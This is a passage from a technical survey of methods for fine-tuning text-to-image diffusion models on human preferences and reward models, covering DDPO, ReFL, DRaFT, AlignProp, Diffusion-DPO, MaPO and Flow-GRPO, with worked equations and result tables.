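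With HERO, the share of normal-looking hands for the prompt "1 hand" rose from 11.9% to 34.2% after 1,152 labels, though about two thirds still looked wrong. D3PO, an earlier method that also learns from live labels, needed about 5,000 to reach 33.3%. Labelling for HERO takes a person about 11 minutes, at half a second per label and about ten seconds per round to choose the best picture.

Four other tasks used 512 labels each. The table shows the share of pictures that met all of a task's conditions.

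| Task | Original model | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

For the mountain images, training on PickScore, a general reward model, made the results slightly worse than no training, even though it ran for 50 rounds and HERO for only eight. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame in front of it, so a score based on general taste works against a prompt that asks for one. But rewriting the prompt solved most of the problem without any training.

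HERO's success rates need some care because the three people who gave the labels also judged the results. The test pictures also started from the favoured noise, so the rates reflect the choice of noise as well as the improved model. Some of what the model learned transferred to other prompts. After training with one suggestive prompt to avoid nudity, it produced safe pictures 87.0% of the time on 14 other risky prompts, up from 57.5%, though that test also used the saved noise.

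### Many pictures, one score each

Generating pictures takes most of the computation, and DPOK's 20,000 pictures for a single prompt are typical. With 50 denoising steps and guidance that runs the network twice per step, each picture takes 100 passes through the network, so 20,000 pictures take two million passes before any training on them. HERO reduces training time by updating the model only on the last few denoising steps, which cut a round on the hand task from 595 seconds to 150. This may work better for correcting faults in detail than faults in composition, because composition settles in the early steps.

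Training on many different prompts is harder still. *PRDP* (2024), which proposes a rival method, describes DPOK as working on about 200 prompts and DDPO on about 400, and finds DDPO unstable beyond that. On the roughly 100,000 prompts of HPD v2, DDPO's training failed. The likely reason is that DDPO relies on a running average of each prompt's scores, and with so many prompts, the same one seldom comes up often enough to give a reliable average. When *PRDP* removed the averages from a run with only 45 prompts, DDPO became unstable there too.

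*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) identifies another source of noise in the learning signal. It proves that DDPO's update for a single step amounts to ordinary denoising training with a different target. Ordinary training pairs x_t with the clean picture x_0 it came from, while DDPO in effect pairs it with x_(t−1), which is still noisy. Both targets lead to the same ideal network, but the noisy one makes each estimate vary more, so the model needs more pictures to learn the same thing.

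The policy gradient also weights every step of a trajectory by the same final reward. If 49 steps build a good picture and one spoils a hand, a high score makes all 50 more likely, including the bad one. This averages out over many pictures, because steps that spoil hands turn up more often in pictures with low scores, but it is part of why the method needs so many pictures. Later methods estimate each step's contribution.

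## ReFL: sending the reward's gradient back through the image

DDPO and DPOK use only the reward model's score, which is a single number. But a reward model such as ImageReward is a neural network, so we can also compute the gradient of its score with respect to the picture. This gradient gives how the score would change if any one colour value of a pixel rose slightly. For a 512 by 512 picture, the gradient contains 786,432 numbers.

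The chain rule turns this into a gradient for the generator's weights θ:

∇_θ r(c, x_0) = (∂x_0/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_x r(c, x_0)

The first factor describes how each weight affects each pixel, and the second how each pixel affects the score. In a latent model, the gradient also passes through the decoder.

In the earlier example of a one-value picture, the mean is 0 and the draw is 0.3. If the reward is −(x − 1)², its gradient at 0.3 is 1.4, so a single picture is enough to show that the mean should rise. With a policy gradient, we would have only the reward, −0.49, and would need other draws to tell whether that is good or bad. But ReFL needs a differentiable reward, which rules out using a person's click.

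### One late step

The first method to train a diffusion model this way was ReFL, short for reward feedback learning, from Xu and colleagues. Each round works as follows:

1. Update the generator on ordinary captioned pictures with the usual denoising loss.
2. Draw random noise x_T for a prompt and pick a random step near the end of sampling. Denoise up to that step without storing what a gradient would need.
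3. Run the network once more, this time storing everything, and jump straight to the predicted clean image.
4. Score that image and send the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and that one run of the network.

The ordinary training in the first step keeps the generator from overfitting to the reward. The team uses half of each batch of 128 for this training and also multiplies the reward loss by 0.001.

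ReFL picks its step from the last ten because ImageReward's scores are less reliable earlier. Xu and colleagues generated pictures in 40 steps from different random starts and scored the predicted clean image along the way. Every picture scored low up to about step 15, counting from the noise, probably because blurry predictions are unlike anything ImageReward saw in training. The good pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated them from the bad ones.

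Xu and colleagues report that using only the last step made training very unstable and gave bad results, but they don't explain why. A likely reason is that so little noise remains at that step that it can change only fine texture and colour, so the whole reward signal goes into changing those. The problem may also have been specific to their setup. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained on the last step alone without these problems and got slightly higher scores than with ReFL. They trained only a small set of added weights, at higher numerical precision than Xu and colleagues used.

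### How ReFL compared

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, all using ImageReward as the scorer, and had people rank the pictures. The table shows how often each method's pictures beat the original model's.

| Method | 466 prompts from real users | 90 difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Labelling bad pictures "Weird image." | 55.2% | 51.7% |
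| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

RAFT repeatedly generates pictures, keeps the best and trains on them. Its results got worse with each round, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. ReFL ranked first, but in direct comparisons it beat the "Weird image." method only 52% of the time.

The gains look much larger on automatic scores. When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise HPSv2, ReFL lifted the average from 0.270 to 0.343, while the best of the older generators they list, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, scored 0.279. Because HPSv2 was also the training target, a lead this large is as much a sign of possible overfitting to the score as of better images.

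ReFL gives no direct signal to the first 30 of its 40 steps, which settle the composition. Training the later steps still changes the earlier ones, because every step uses the same network. Clark and colleagues tested this effect with a model trained only on the last step, sampling partly with its new weights and partly with the original ones. The pictures changed substantially only when the new weights ran for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. But the layout is nearly fixed by the time ReFL computes a gradient, so the gradient carries no information about whether a different layout would have scored higher.

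### Gradients through the whole chain

The obvious remedy is to carry the gradient from the finished image back through every denoising step. In 2023, Clark and colleagues tried this with DRaFT, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues did so with AlignProp, described in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*.

Memory is the first obstacle. To send a gradient back through a network, a program needs the intermediate values (activations) from every layer. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the cost for Stable Diffusion at about 20 gigabytes for one step and one picture, and therefore about a terabyte for 50 steps. Both teams cut this in two ways:

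- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** freezes the original weights W and adds a product of two thin matrices, so a layer computes Wx + BAx. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer and an inner size of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In AlignProp this halved the memory, to about 500 gigabytes.
- **Gradient checkpointing** stores only a few values, such as the noisy picture x_t at each step, and recomputes the rest on the way back. This brought AlignProp down to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics processor, but roughly doubled the computation per update.

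The second obstacle is that the gradient can grow or shrink too much as it passes back through the steps. Each step multiplies it by a matrix describing how x_(t−1) depends on x_t. If every step enlarged it by 10%, 50 steps would enlarge it about 117 times; if every step shrank it by 10%, about half a percent would remain. Clark and colleagues found that gradients did explode as they passed through more steps. Limiting their size helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

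The simplest approach is to truncate the gradient, as DRaFT-K does by backpropagating through only the last K sampling steps. The table shows average HPSv2 scores after training with HPSv2 as the reward.

| Method | Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.270 |
| DRaFT-50 | all 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | last 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | last 5 | 0.350 |
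| DRaFT-1 | last 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | last 1, averaged | 0.354 |

DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, has the network remove it, and sums the gradients from several repetitions of this process. With two repetitions, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and used about 10% more computation. Clark and colleagues report that their approach was more than 200 times faster than DDPO at raising the aesthetic predictor's score.

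Prabhudesai and colleagues instead choose K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. When they sent the gradient through all 50 steps every time, their model collapsed within two passes through the training data and produced the same picture for every prompt. Always stopping after the same few steps would train the model only on the late steps of generation. In their tests, random K gave a higher HPSv2 reward (3.30 on their scale) than a fixed K of 10 (3.14) or 1 (2.91). Crowd workers also preferred AlignProp's pictures to ReFL's, 71.2% of the time for quality and 65.0% for matching the prompt. AlignProp reached in 48 minutes an HPSv2 score that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same hardware.

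Later tests don't settle the disagreement. Kim and Sim (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several of these methods in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. ReFL raised the score on HPSv2.1, a revised HPSv2, from 23.6 to 35.0, while AlignProp reached only 24.9. DRaFT with K = 1 reached only 26.9, although it is one of Clark and colleagues' strongest versions. The ranking evidently depends a good deal on settings such as the learning rate and training length.

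Other methods train early steps without passing the gradient through the whole chain. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes DRTune as training a few steps spread along the trajectory and blocking the gradient from passing between them. *LeapAlign* (2026) picks two random points on the trajectory and replaces the steps between them with one large jump, and the steps from the second point to the finished picture with another. The gradient passes only through these two jumps, so memory use stays constant. Wang and colleagues object that a long jump can land far from the real picture, which makes the gradient unreliable. Their method, FlowBP, stores the real trajectory without gradients and recomputes only selected steps. It beat the earlier gradient methods on most automatic measures for three flow-matching models.

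### Recovering the picture with known noise

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, avoid the chain altogether. ReFL can't use early steps because the predicted clean image is too poor to score. Their method, Direct-Align, starts from a finished picture x_0 and adds noise ε that the program itself has chosen. Since the program knows the noise, it can take most of it away again exactly and leave only a small share δ for the network to estimate. With the flow-matching weights, the recovered picture is

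x̂_0 = [x_t − δ · ε_θ(x_t, t) − (t − δ) · ε] / (1 − t)

This returns x_0 if the network's noise estimate ε_θ is perfect. Any error in the estimate reaches the picture multiplied by δ/(1 − t), compared with t/(1 − t) for an ordinary prediction. At t = 0.95 and δ = 0.025, those factors are 0.5 and 19. The reward model therefore receives a recognisable picture even when x_t is 95% noise, and the gradient flows back through the network's small contribution to that picture. This gradient only approximates the full one because it omits how later steps would respond to a change in an early one.

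Shen and colleagues used Direct-Align to compare training on different parts of the trajectory, with PickScore as the reward. For each of 200 prompts, annotators looked at pictures from three models and marked the worst picture as hacked if it was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. They most often marked pictures from the model trained only on the last quarter of the noise levels. Direct-Align therefore gives late steps less weight.

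But reaching the early steps wasn't enough. The team trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward and had annotators, five per prompt, grade pictures for 500 prompts. The last three columns show how many pictures the annotators graded "excellent".

| Model | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
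| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Direct-Align with SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Direct-Align alone raised the reward but made the pictures worse than the original model's. The improvement came from a change to the reward, which Shen and colleagues call semantic relative preference optimisation (SRPO). SRPO scores the same picture twice, once with a wanted phrase such as "Realistic photo" added before the prompt and once with an unwanted one such as "CG Render", and trains on the difference. They observe that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. If a reddish tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the subtraction removes it.

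The model that people liked best ended with the same HPSv2.1 score as the original. Part of its lead comes from the phrases, since only SRPO received an explicit request for realism, which was one of the qualities the annotators graded. SRPO also scored slightly lower than the original on GenEval (0.665 against 0.678), which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects.

### Why exact gradients find errors quickly

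A reward model's scores can be badly wrong for pictures unlike those it was trained on. A policy gradient can exploit such an error only after the generator happens to generate a picture that benefits from it. A reward gradient points directly towards the error, because it is the direction in which the score rises fastest, whether or not a person would notice the change.

Image classifiers have the same weakness. In an adversarial attack, an attacker uses the classifier's gradient to alter a picture imperceptibly so that the classifier mislabels it. Clark and colleagues produced a visible version by training a generator, with a classifier as the reward, to draw a mouse that the classifier would call a cat. The generator drew a mouse-shaped animal with cat-like texture. When they used the aesthetic predictor as the reward, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near copies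 of one high-scoring image.

Clark and colleagues tried three ways to limit the damage: a KL penalty, early stopping, and multiplying the trained LoRA weights by a number below 1, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, shrinking the LoRA weights worked best.

### Training on a flattened reward

Kim and Sim change the gradient instead. They suspect that a reward model is least trustworthy where its score is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the picture makes the score drop. They measure sharpness as

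S = r(x) − lowest r(x + δ) over all changes δ smaller than ρ

and estimate the lowest score by moving the picture a distance ρ against the reward's gradient. While they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, and both measures of quality are reward models themselves.

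RSA-FT addresses this by training on the lowest score nearby instead of the picture's own score. Suppose picture A scores 0.9 but drops to 0.3 after a tiny change, while picture B scores 0.7 and drops only to 0.65. RSA-FT favours B, whereas ordinary training favours A. In each update, the program shifts the finished picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score, does the same to the generator's weights, and computes the training gradient at the shifted picture and weights. The reward model needs no retraining, but every update requires extra gradient computations.

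The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which started at 23.6 on HPSv2.1 and −0.07 on ImageReward. All the methods trained on HPSv2, so ImageReward is the more independent check.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with RSA-FT | ImageReward | ImageReward with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT, K = 1 | 26.9 | 28.3 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.9 | 32.0 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 35.0 | 35.8 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
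| DRTune | 34.9 | 35.6 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Both scores rose in every case. The gain was by far the largest for AlignProp, but its training reward had barely moved before, so part of the benefit may come from steadier training rather than less reward hacking. The improvements on FLUX.1-dev were small. Kim and Sim report that ImageReward rose from 0.913 to 0.932 with ReFL.

Seventeen people also compared pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, each trained with ReFL or DRTune. They preferred the RSA-FT versions 57% to 65% of the time for looks and 57% to 68% of the time for matching the prompt. Kim and Sim call this only supporting evidence because the study was too small for firm conclusions. RSA-FT doesn't reliably keep a model close to the original. The FID against the original model's pictures fell from 76 to 49 with ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

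## Diffusion-DPO: training on preferred and rejected images without a reward model

The methods so far train the generator on a score, and it can learn to exploit the score's errors. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2023, trains the generator without a reward model, directly on preference pairs such as the choices that Pick-a-Pic users made between two pictures. It also generates no pictures during training, so each update takes much less compute than in DDPO.

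### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models, also in 2023. Training with a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β has a known ideal result:

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · e^(r(c,x)/β) / Z(c)

Here p_ref is the reference model, and Z(c) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

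r(c, x) = β · log[p*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)] + β · log Z(c)

Any model p_θ is therefore the ideal result for some reward, called its implicit reward. It is high for outputs that p_θ makes more likely than the reference model does. Nobody can compute Z(c), which sums over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(c) cancels. With x^w for the winner, x^l for the loser and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the loss for one pair is

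L = −log σ(β · log[p_θ(x^w|c) / p_ref(x^w|c)] − β · log[p_θ(x^l|c) / p_ref(x^l|c)])

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the winner twice as likely as before and the loser half as likely. The difference in brackets is 0.5 · (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.69, so the model's implicit reward gives the winner a 67% chance of being preferred.

### Replacing the probability of an image

A diffusion model can't supply p_θ(x_0|c), so Diffusion-DPO makes three substitutions. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes them.

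The first replaces the finished picture with its whole trajectory. The derivation assumes that trajectories have rewards too, and that the reward of x_0 is the average over all trajectories that end in it. As in DPOK, the KL penalty also applies to trajectories, so it can count changes to the path that leave the picture as it was. In return, the log-ratio becomes a sum over denoising steps:

log[p_θ(x_0, …, x_T|c) / p_ref(x_0, …, x_T|c)] = Σ_t log[p_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t, c) / p_ref(x_(t−1)|x_t, c)]

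This sum is inside log σ, so an exact update would need all T steps. The second substitution estimates the sum by taking one random step and multiplying its term by T. Because −log σ is convex, the average of the single-step losses is at least as large as the exact loss, by Jensen's inequality, so training minimises an upper bound.

The bound is higher when steps disagree. If a trajectory had two steps with scaled differences of 2 and −2, their average would be 0 and the exact loss 0.693. The single-step losses are 0.127 and 2.127, which average 1.127. Training therefore pushes every step to favour the winner, including steps that had nothing to do with the user's choice. If two pictures differ only in texture, the steps that settled the composition still get the label. (Later methods score single steps or regions of the image.)

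The third substitution changes how the noisy pictures are produced. A preference dataset contains only finished pictures, usually from other generators, and sampling the paths by which the current model could have reached them is impractical. Diffusion-DPO instead adds random noise ε to both the preferred and rejected pictures with the usual mixing formula. This is fast, but the resulting x_t may not resemble any intermediate picture the model produces during generation. Training also never uses pictures generated by the current model.

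With added noise, the log-ratios become differences between squared errors. Write e_θ for the error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² of the model in training and e_ref for the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. The final loss is

L = −log σ(−k · [(e_θ^w − e_ref^w) − (e_θ^l − e_ref^l)])

where k is β · T times a weight for the noise level, which most implementations keep constant. The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the winner, or worse at denoising the loser, relative to the reference model. One update on a pair takes four passes forward through a network, two for each model. In DDPO, a single picture can take 100 before training on it begins.

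### How the loss can fall while the model gets worse

Take k = 50. At the start the two models are identical, so both differences are zero.

| | Winner's error | Loser's error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.693 |
| Winner improves, loser worsens | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.127 |
| Both worsen | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.201 |

In the second row, the two changes of 0.02 add up to 0.04. Multiplying by k gives 2, and −log σ(2) is 0.127. In the third row, the loser's error has risen by 0.04 and the winner's by 0.01. The difference of 0.03, multiplied by k, is 1.5, which gives a loss of 0.201. This is far below the starting loss, even though the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image.

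Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Diffusion-SDPO* when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2. The gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both errors rose, and over 2,000 updates the generated images became oversaturated and distorted. One reason is that an error can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so it is easier to widen the gap by raising the error on the rejected image. The same weights also denoise both images, so getting worse at one tends to make the model worse at the other.

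Their remedy weakens the loser's part of the update whenever it would hurt the winner. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights. If λ scales the loser's gradient and η is the step size, the update is −η · (g_w − λ · g_l), and for a small step the winner's error changes by about

−η · (‖g_w‖² − λ · g_w · g_l)

This is zero or negative as long as λ is at most ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l). If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, any positive λ meets the condition. For example, in a model with two weights, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the limit is 1/2. Using the full loser gradient (λ = 1) would raise the winner's error by η. At λ = 1/2, the winner's error stays the same and the loser's rises by η/2, so the gap still grows.

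Computing these gradients separately makes training about 72% slower. Fu and colleagues therefore use the gradients with respect to the network's output, which the program already has, and shrink λ further as a safety margin. This barely changes the scores. The guarantee holds only for small steps, and the shortcut makes it approximate.

The table gives average scores on the HPD v2 test prompts for two generators, each trained on Pick-a-Pic v2.

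| Training | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPSv2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary denoising loss, winners only | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

The safeguard helped a great deal on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only slightly on Stable Diffusion XL. It mattered most for FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, which Fu and colleagues trained on 186,000 pairs of their own. Plain Diffusion-DPO lowered the model's ImageReward score from 0.99 to −0.78 and its GenEval score for including the requested objects from 0.66 to 0.23. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, both scores stayed close to their starting values. With the safeguard and the original learning rate, they rose to 1.11 and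 0.71. All these results are automatic scores, with no human judges.

### What the trained model has learned about preferences

Diffusion-DPO's loss is meant to make the generator act as a reward model too, so its implicit reward should be higher for the picture people chose. Kang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2's validation set. The implicit reward of the published Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 favored the chosen picture in 48.3% of pairs, no better than guessing. The model's pictures still beat the original model's on every automatic score the team used, so a model can make better pictures even if its implicit reward can't predict which of two existing pictures people prefer.

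Kang and colleagues argue that the frozen reference model limits training. They replace it with the current model every few dozen updates, but stop replacing it once it has moved a set distance from the original. Without that limit, frequent replacement ruined the generator. They also give more weight to the highest noise levels, where the implicit rewards are small. Together these changes raised the implicit reward's accuracy to 60.1%. Averaged over five automatic scores, the trained model beat the original on 78.8% of prompts, up from 69.4%, and most of that gain came from replacing the reference. Lowering β from 5,000 to 1,000 without these changes gave 69.5%.

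Another approach postpones the push away from the loser until sampling. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, train one copy of the generator on winners and another on losers, both with the ordinary denoising loss. At each sampling step they compute

ε̃ = ε_ref + s · (ε_winners − ε_losers)

This is the guidance formula with preference in place of the prompt. Neither copy learns to denoise anything badly, and a user can adjust the strength s without retraining. On Stable Diffusion XL, the resulting images scored higher than the original model's in 70.8% of automatic comparisons, against 65.2% for Diffusion-DPO. The extra networks slow sampling, though Jiang and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the combination.

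### D3PO and labels for single images

D3PO, also from 2023, applies DPO to images by treating each denoising step as a decision, as DDPO does. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* explains that D3PO replaces the reward of the finished picture with Q(x_t, x_(t−1)), the value of taking a particular step from a particular noisy picture. For the ideal model, Q equals β · log[p_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t, c) / p_ref(x_(t−1)|x_t, c)], so the DPO loss applies to single steps. People compare pictures that the model has just made, so the program can store their real trajectories instead of approximating them with added noise. However, D3PO needs new pictures and labels as training goes on, and it still treats every step of the preferred trajectory as preferred.

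Diffusion-KTO, the method which that paper introduces, doesn't need pairs. Each picture has a label y, which is +1 if someone liked it and −1 if not, and training maximises

U(y · (β · log[p_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t, c) / p_ref(x_(t−1)|x_t, c)] − Q_ref))

Q_ref is a baseline that measures the model's average drift from the reference. U is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve chosen to resemble Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it is 0.25, and falls below 0.01 at plus or minus 5. A picture whose label the model strongly contradicts therefore has little effect on training, which should help when the label is wrong. In Diffusion-DPO, a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts has close to the maximum effect.

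The training data came from Pick-a-Pic v2, with the pairs split into individual pictures, 237,530 labelled as liked and 690,538 as disliked. In 300 human judgements on 100 prompts, people preferred the trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original 75% of the time and to the published Diffusion-DPO model 69% of the time. Because all the labels came from comparisons, the experiment doesn't test likes that people give to a picture on its own. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* points out that if many of the disliked pictures happen to show cats, a model trained on single labels may learn to avoid cats. Pairs avoid this problem because both pictures answer the same prompt.

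### Pairs from older generators

In the table above, training only on the winners worked better than Diffusion-DPO for Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Kang and colleagues also found, but it made Stable Diffusion XL worse. The difference probably comes from the source of the images. Pick-a-Pic's generators were mostly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitating even an average winner improved that model. Stable Diffusion XL was already about as good as the best of those generators.

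Diffusion-DPO is less prone to this problem because it compares two pictures, but the problem can still occur. If both pictures come from weaker models, the preferred one may still be worse than what the generator being trained would make, yet the loss rewards the generator for assigning it a higher probability. According to *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025), moving from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.0 may therefore require collecting preferences again.

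Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, call the distance between the preference data and the reference model "reference mismatch". They argue that DPO assumes the preference pairs come from the ideal model, which is almost never true of real datasets. The KL penalty then keeps the generator close to a reference model that is far from the preference data. Lowering β weakens this penalty, but they argue that it also tends to degrade the images.

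Their method, MaPO, drops the reference model. With ℓ_w and ℓ_l for the model's errors on the winner and the loser, its loss is

L = ℓ_w − (1/β) · log σ(φ(ℓ_w) − φ(ℓ_l)), where φ(ℓ) = (ℓ / (e^ℓ − 1))^β

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the winner. In the second, φ falls from 1 towards 0 as the loser's error grows, so raising that error can lower the loss only by a limited amount. With β = 1, the errors in the earlier example give a loss of 0.811 at the start and 0.781 when the winner's error falls. When both errors rise, the loss rises to 0.814, whereas Diffusion-DPO's loss fell.

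Hong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL for five purposes and, for each, measured the mismatch between the model's pictures and those in the training data. The mismatch was smallest for general preferences and largest for learning to draw a specific object from a few photographs. For cultural representation, safety and cartoon style, MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch. However, the vision-language models that judged those three tests had also helped to select the training pairs, so they may have favoured whatever the model learned from those pairs. MaPO also took 15% less time to train than Diffusion-DPO.

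Tests by other teams are consistent with the claim that MaPO's advantage depends on a mismatch between the training data and the model's own images. In Jiang and colleagues' automatic comparisons on general preferences, the published MaPO version of Stable Diffusion XL beat the original 60.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Diffusion-DPO. The reference model therefore seems worth keeping when the data resembles the model's own images.

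### Choosing better winners

If the preferred images aren't good enough, researchers can look for better ones. Chen and colleagues paired 512 professional photographs with partly repainted copies and trained in two stages. The first stage moves the generator's output towards the photographs and away from its own earlier pictures. The second applies Diffusion-DPO to the 512 pairs. The table compares this two-stage method with Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality.

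| Training | SD 1.5, HPSv3 | SD 1.5, DeQA | SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | SD 3.5 Medium, DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.98 | 3.70 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 6.80 | 3.78 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| Two stages, 512 pairs | 7.33 | 3.96 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

Training the newer generator on the old pairs lowered image quality, while training it on the photographs raised it. This is consistent with the preferred images in the old pairs no longer being good enough. Eighteen people compared images for 60 prompts and also preferred the model trained on photographs. The HPSv3 scores are weaker evidence, because the photographs came from the dataset HPSv3 was trained on.

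Most of the gain came from the photographs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised HPSv3 to 6.83, while the second alone raised it to only 6.11. AI-generated pictures also worked as winners: when Chen and colleagues used popular ones from the sharing site Civitai, HPSv3 reached 8.67 and DeQA 4.01. Popularity on Civitai is implicit feedback, because nobody there was asked to compare two pictures. Careful selection of the winners seems to matter more than whether they are photographs.

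The first stage comes from Diffusion-DRO, the method in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*. It uses 500 good pictures as winners, and a recent copy of the model generates the losers during training, so they show the model's current faults. The loss lowers the model's error on the winners and pushes its predictions on the losers away from the copy's. Once the gap for a pair reaches a threshold, the pair no longer affects training, which limits the damage from a gap that keeps growing.

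Despite the title, the experiments used a reward model to select the 500 winners, taking the pictures in Pick-a-Pic v2 with the highest HPSv2 scores. People preferred Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-DRO to the original in 75% of comparisons. To separate the effect of the method from that of the selection, the team also trained the original on the same 500 pictures and then applied Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DRO won only 56.7% of comparisons with that model, so much of its advantage over the original seems to come from the 500 pictures.

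Xian and colleagues use one picture with two captions instead of two pictures. They take a captioned image and have a language model change the caption so that it no longer fits, for example by replacing "inside" with "outside". The correct caption is labeled as preferred and the altered one as rejected. The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but compares the model's errors on the same noisy picture under the two captions. Since the picture is the same, how attractive it is can't explain the label, and the generator has to use the prompt.

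They report better preference and prompt-matching scores than Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO achieve on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from fine-tuning the generator on a million high-quality captioned images before using the altered captions. The generator can learn from the altered captions to put the cat inside the box, but not which of two correct pictures a person would prefer.

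## Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT: learning from a group of images for one prompt

Diffusion-DPO never trains on images generated by the current model. DDPO does, but its training becomes unstable with many prompts, and it needs random sampling steps, which most newer generators lack.

In May 2025 two teams tackled both problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had developed for language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both generate several images for one prompt and judge each against the rest of its group. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on this approach.

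### Why a flow-matching model has no step probabilities

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the generators in most of these experiments, are flow-matching models. Their usual sampler adds no noise, so a given x_t can lead to only one next picture, x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, t). A policy gradient can't make this step more likely because it is already certain. If an update changes the velocity even slightly, the old step becomes impossible under the new model, and the ratio ρ that DDPO uses to compare the new model with the old one has no useful value.

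The sampler also produces the same image every time it starts from the same noise, so repeating a run can't show whether a slightly different step would have led to a better image.

### Adding noise without changing the distribution

Flow-GRPO makes the steps random during training by adding noise to each of them. Noise alone would spoil the pictures, so the velocity needs a correction:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · [v_θ + (σ_t² / 2t) · ε̂] + σ_t · √Δ · z

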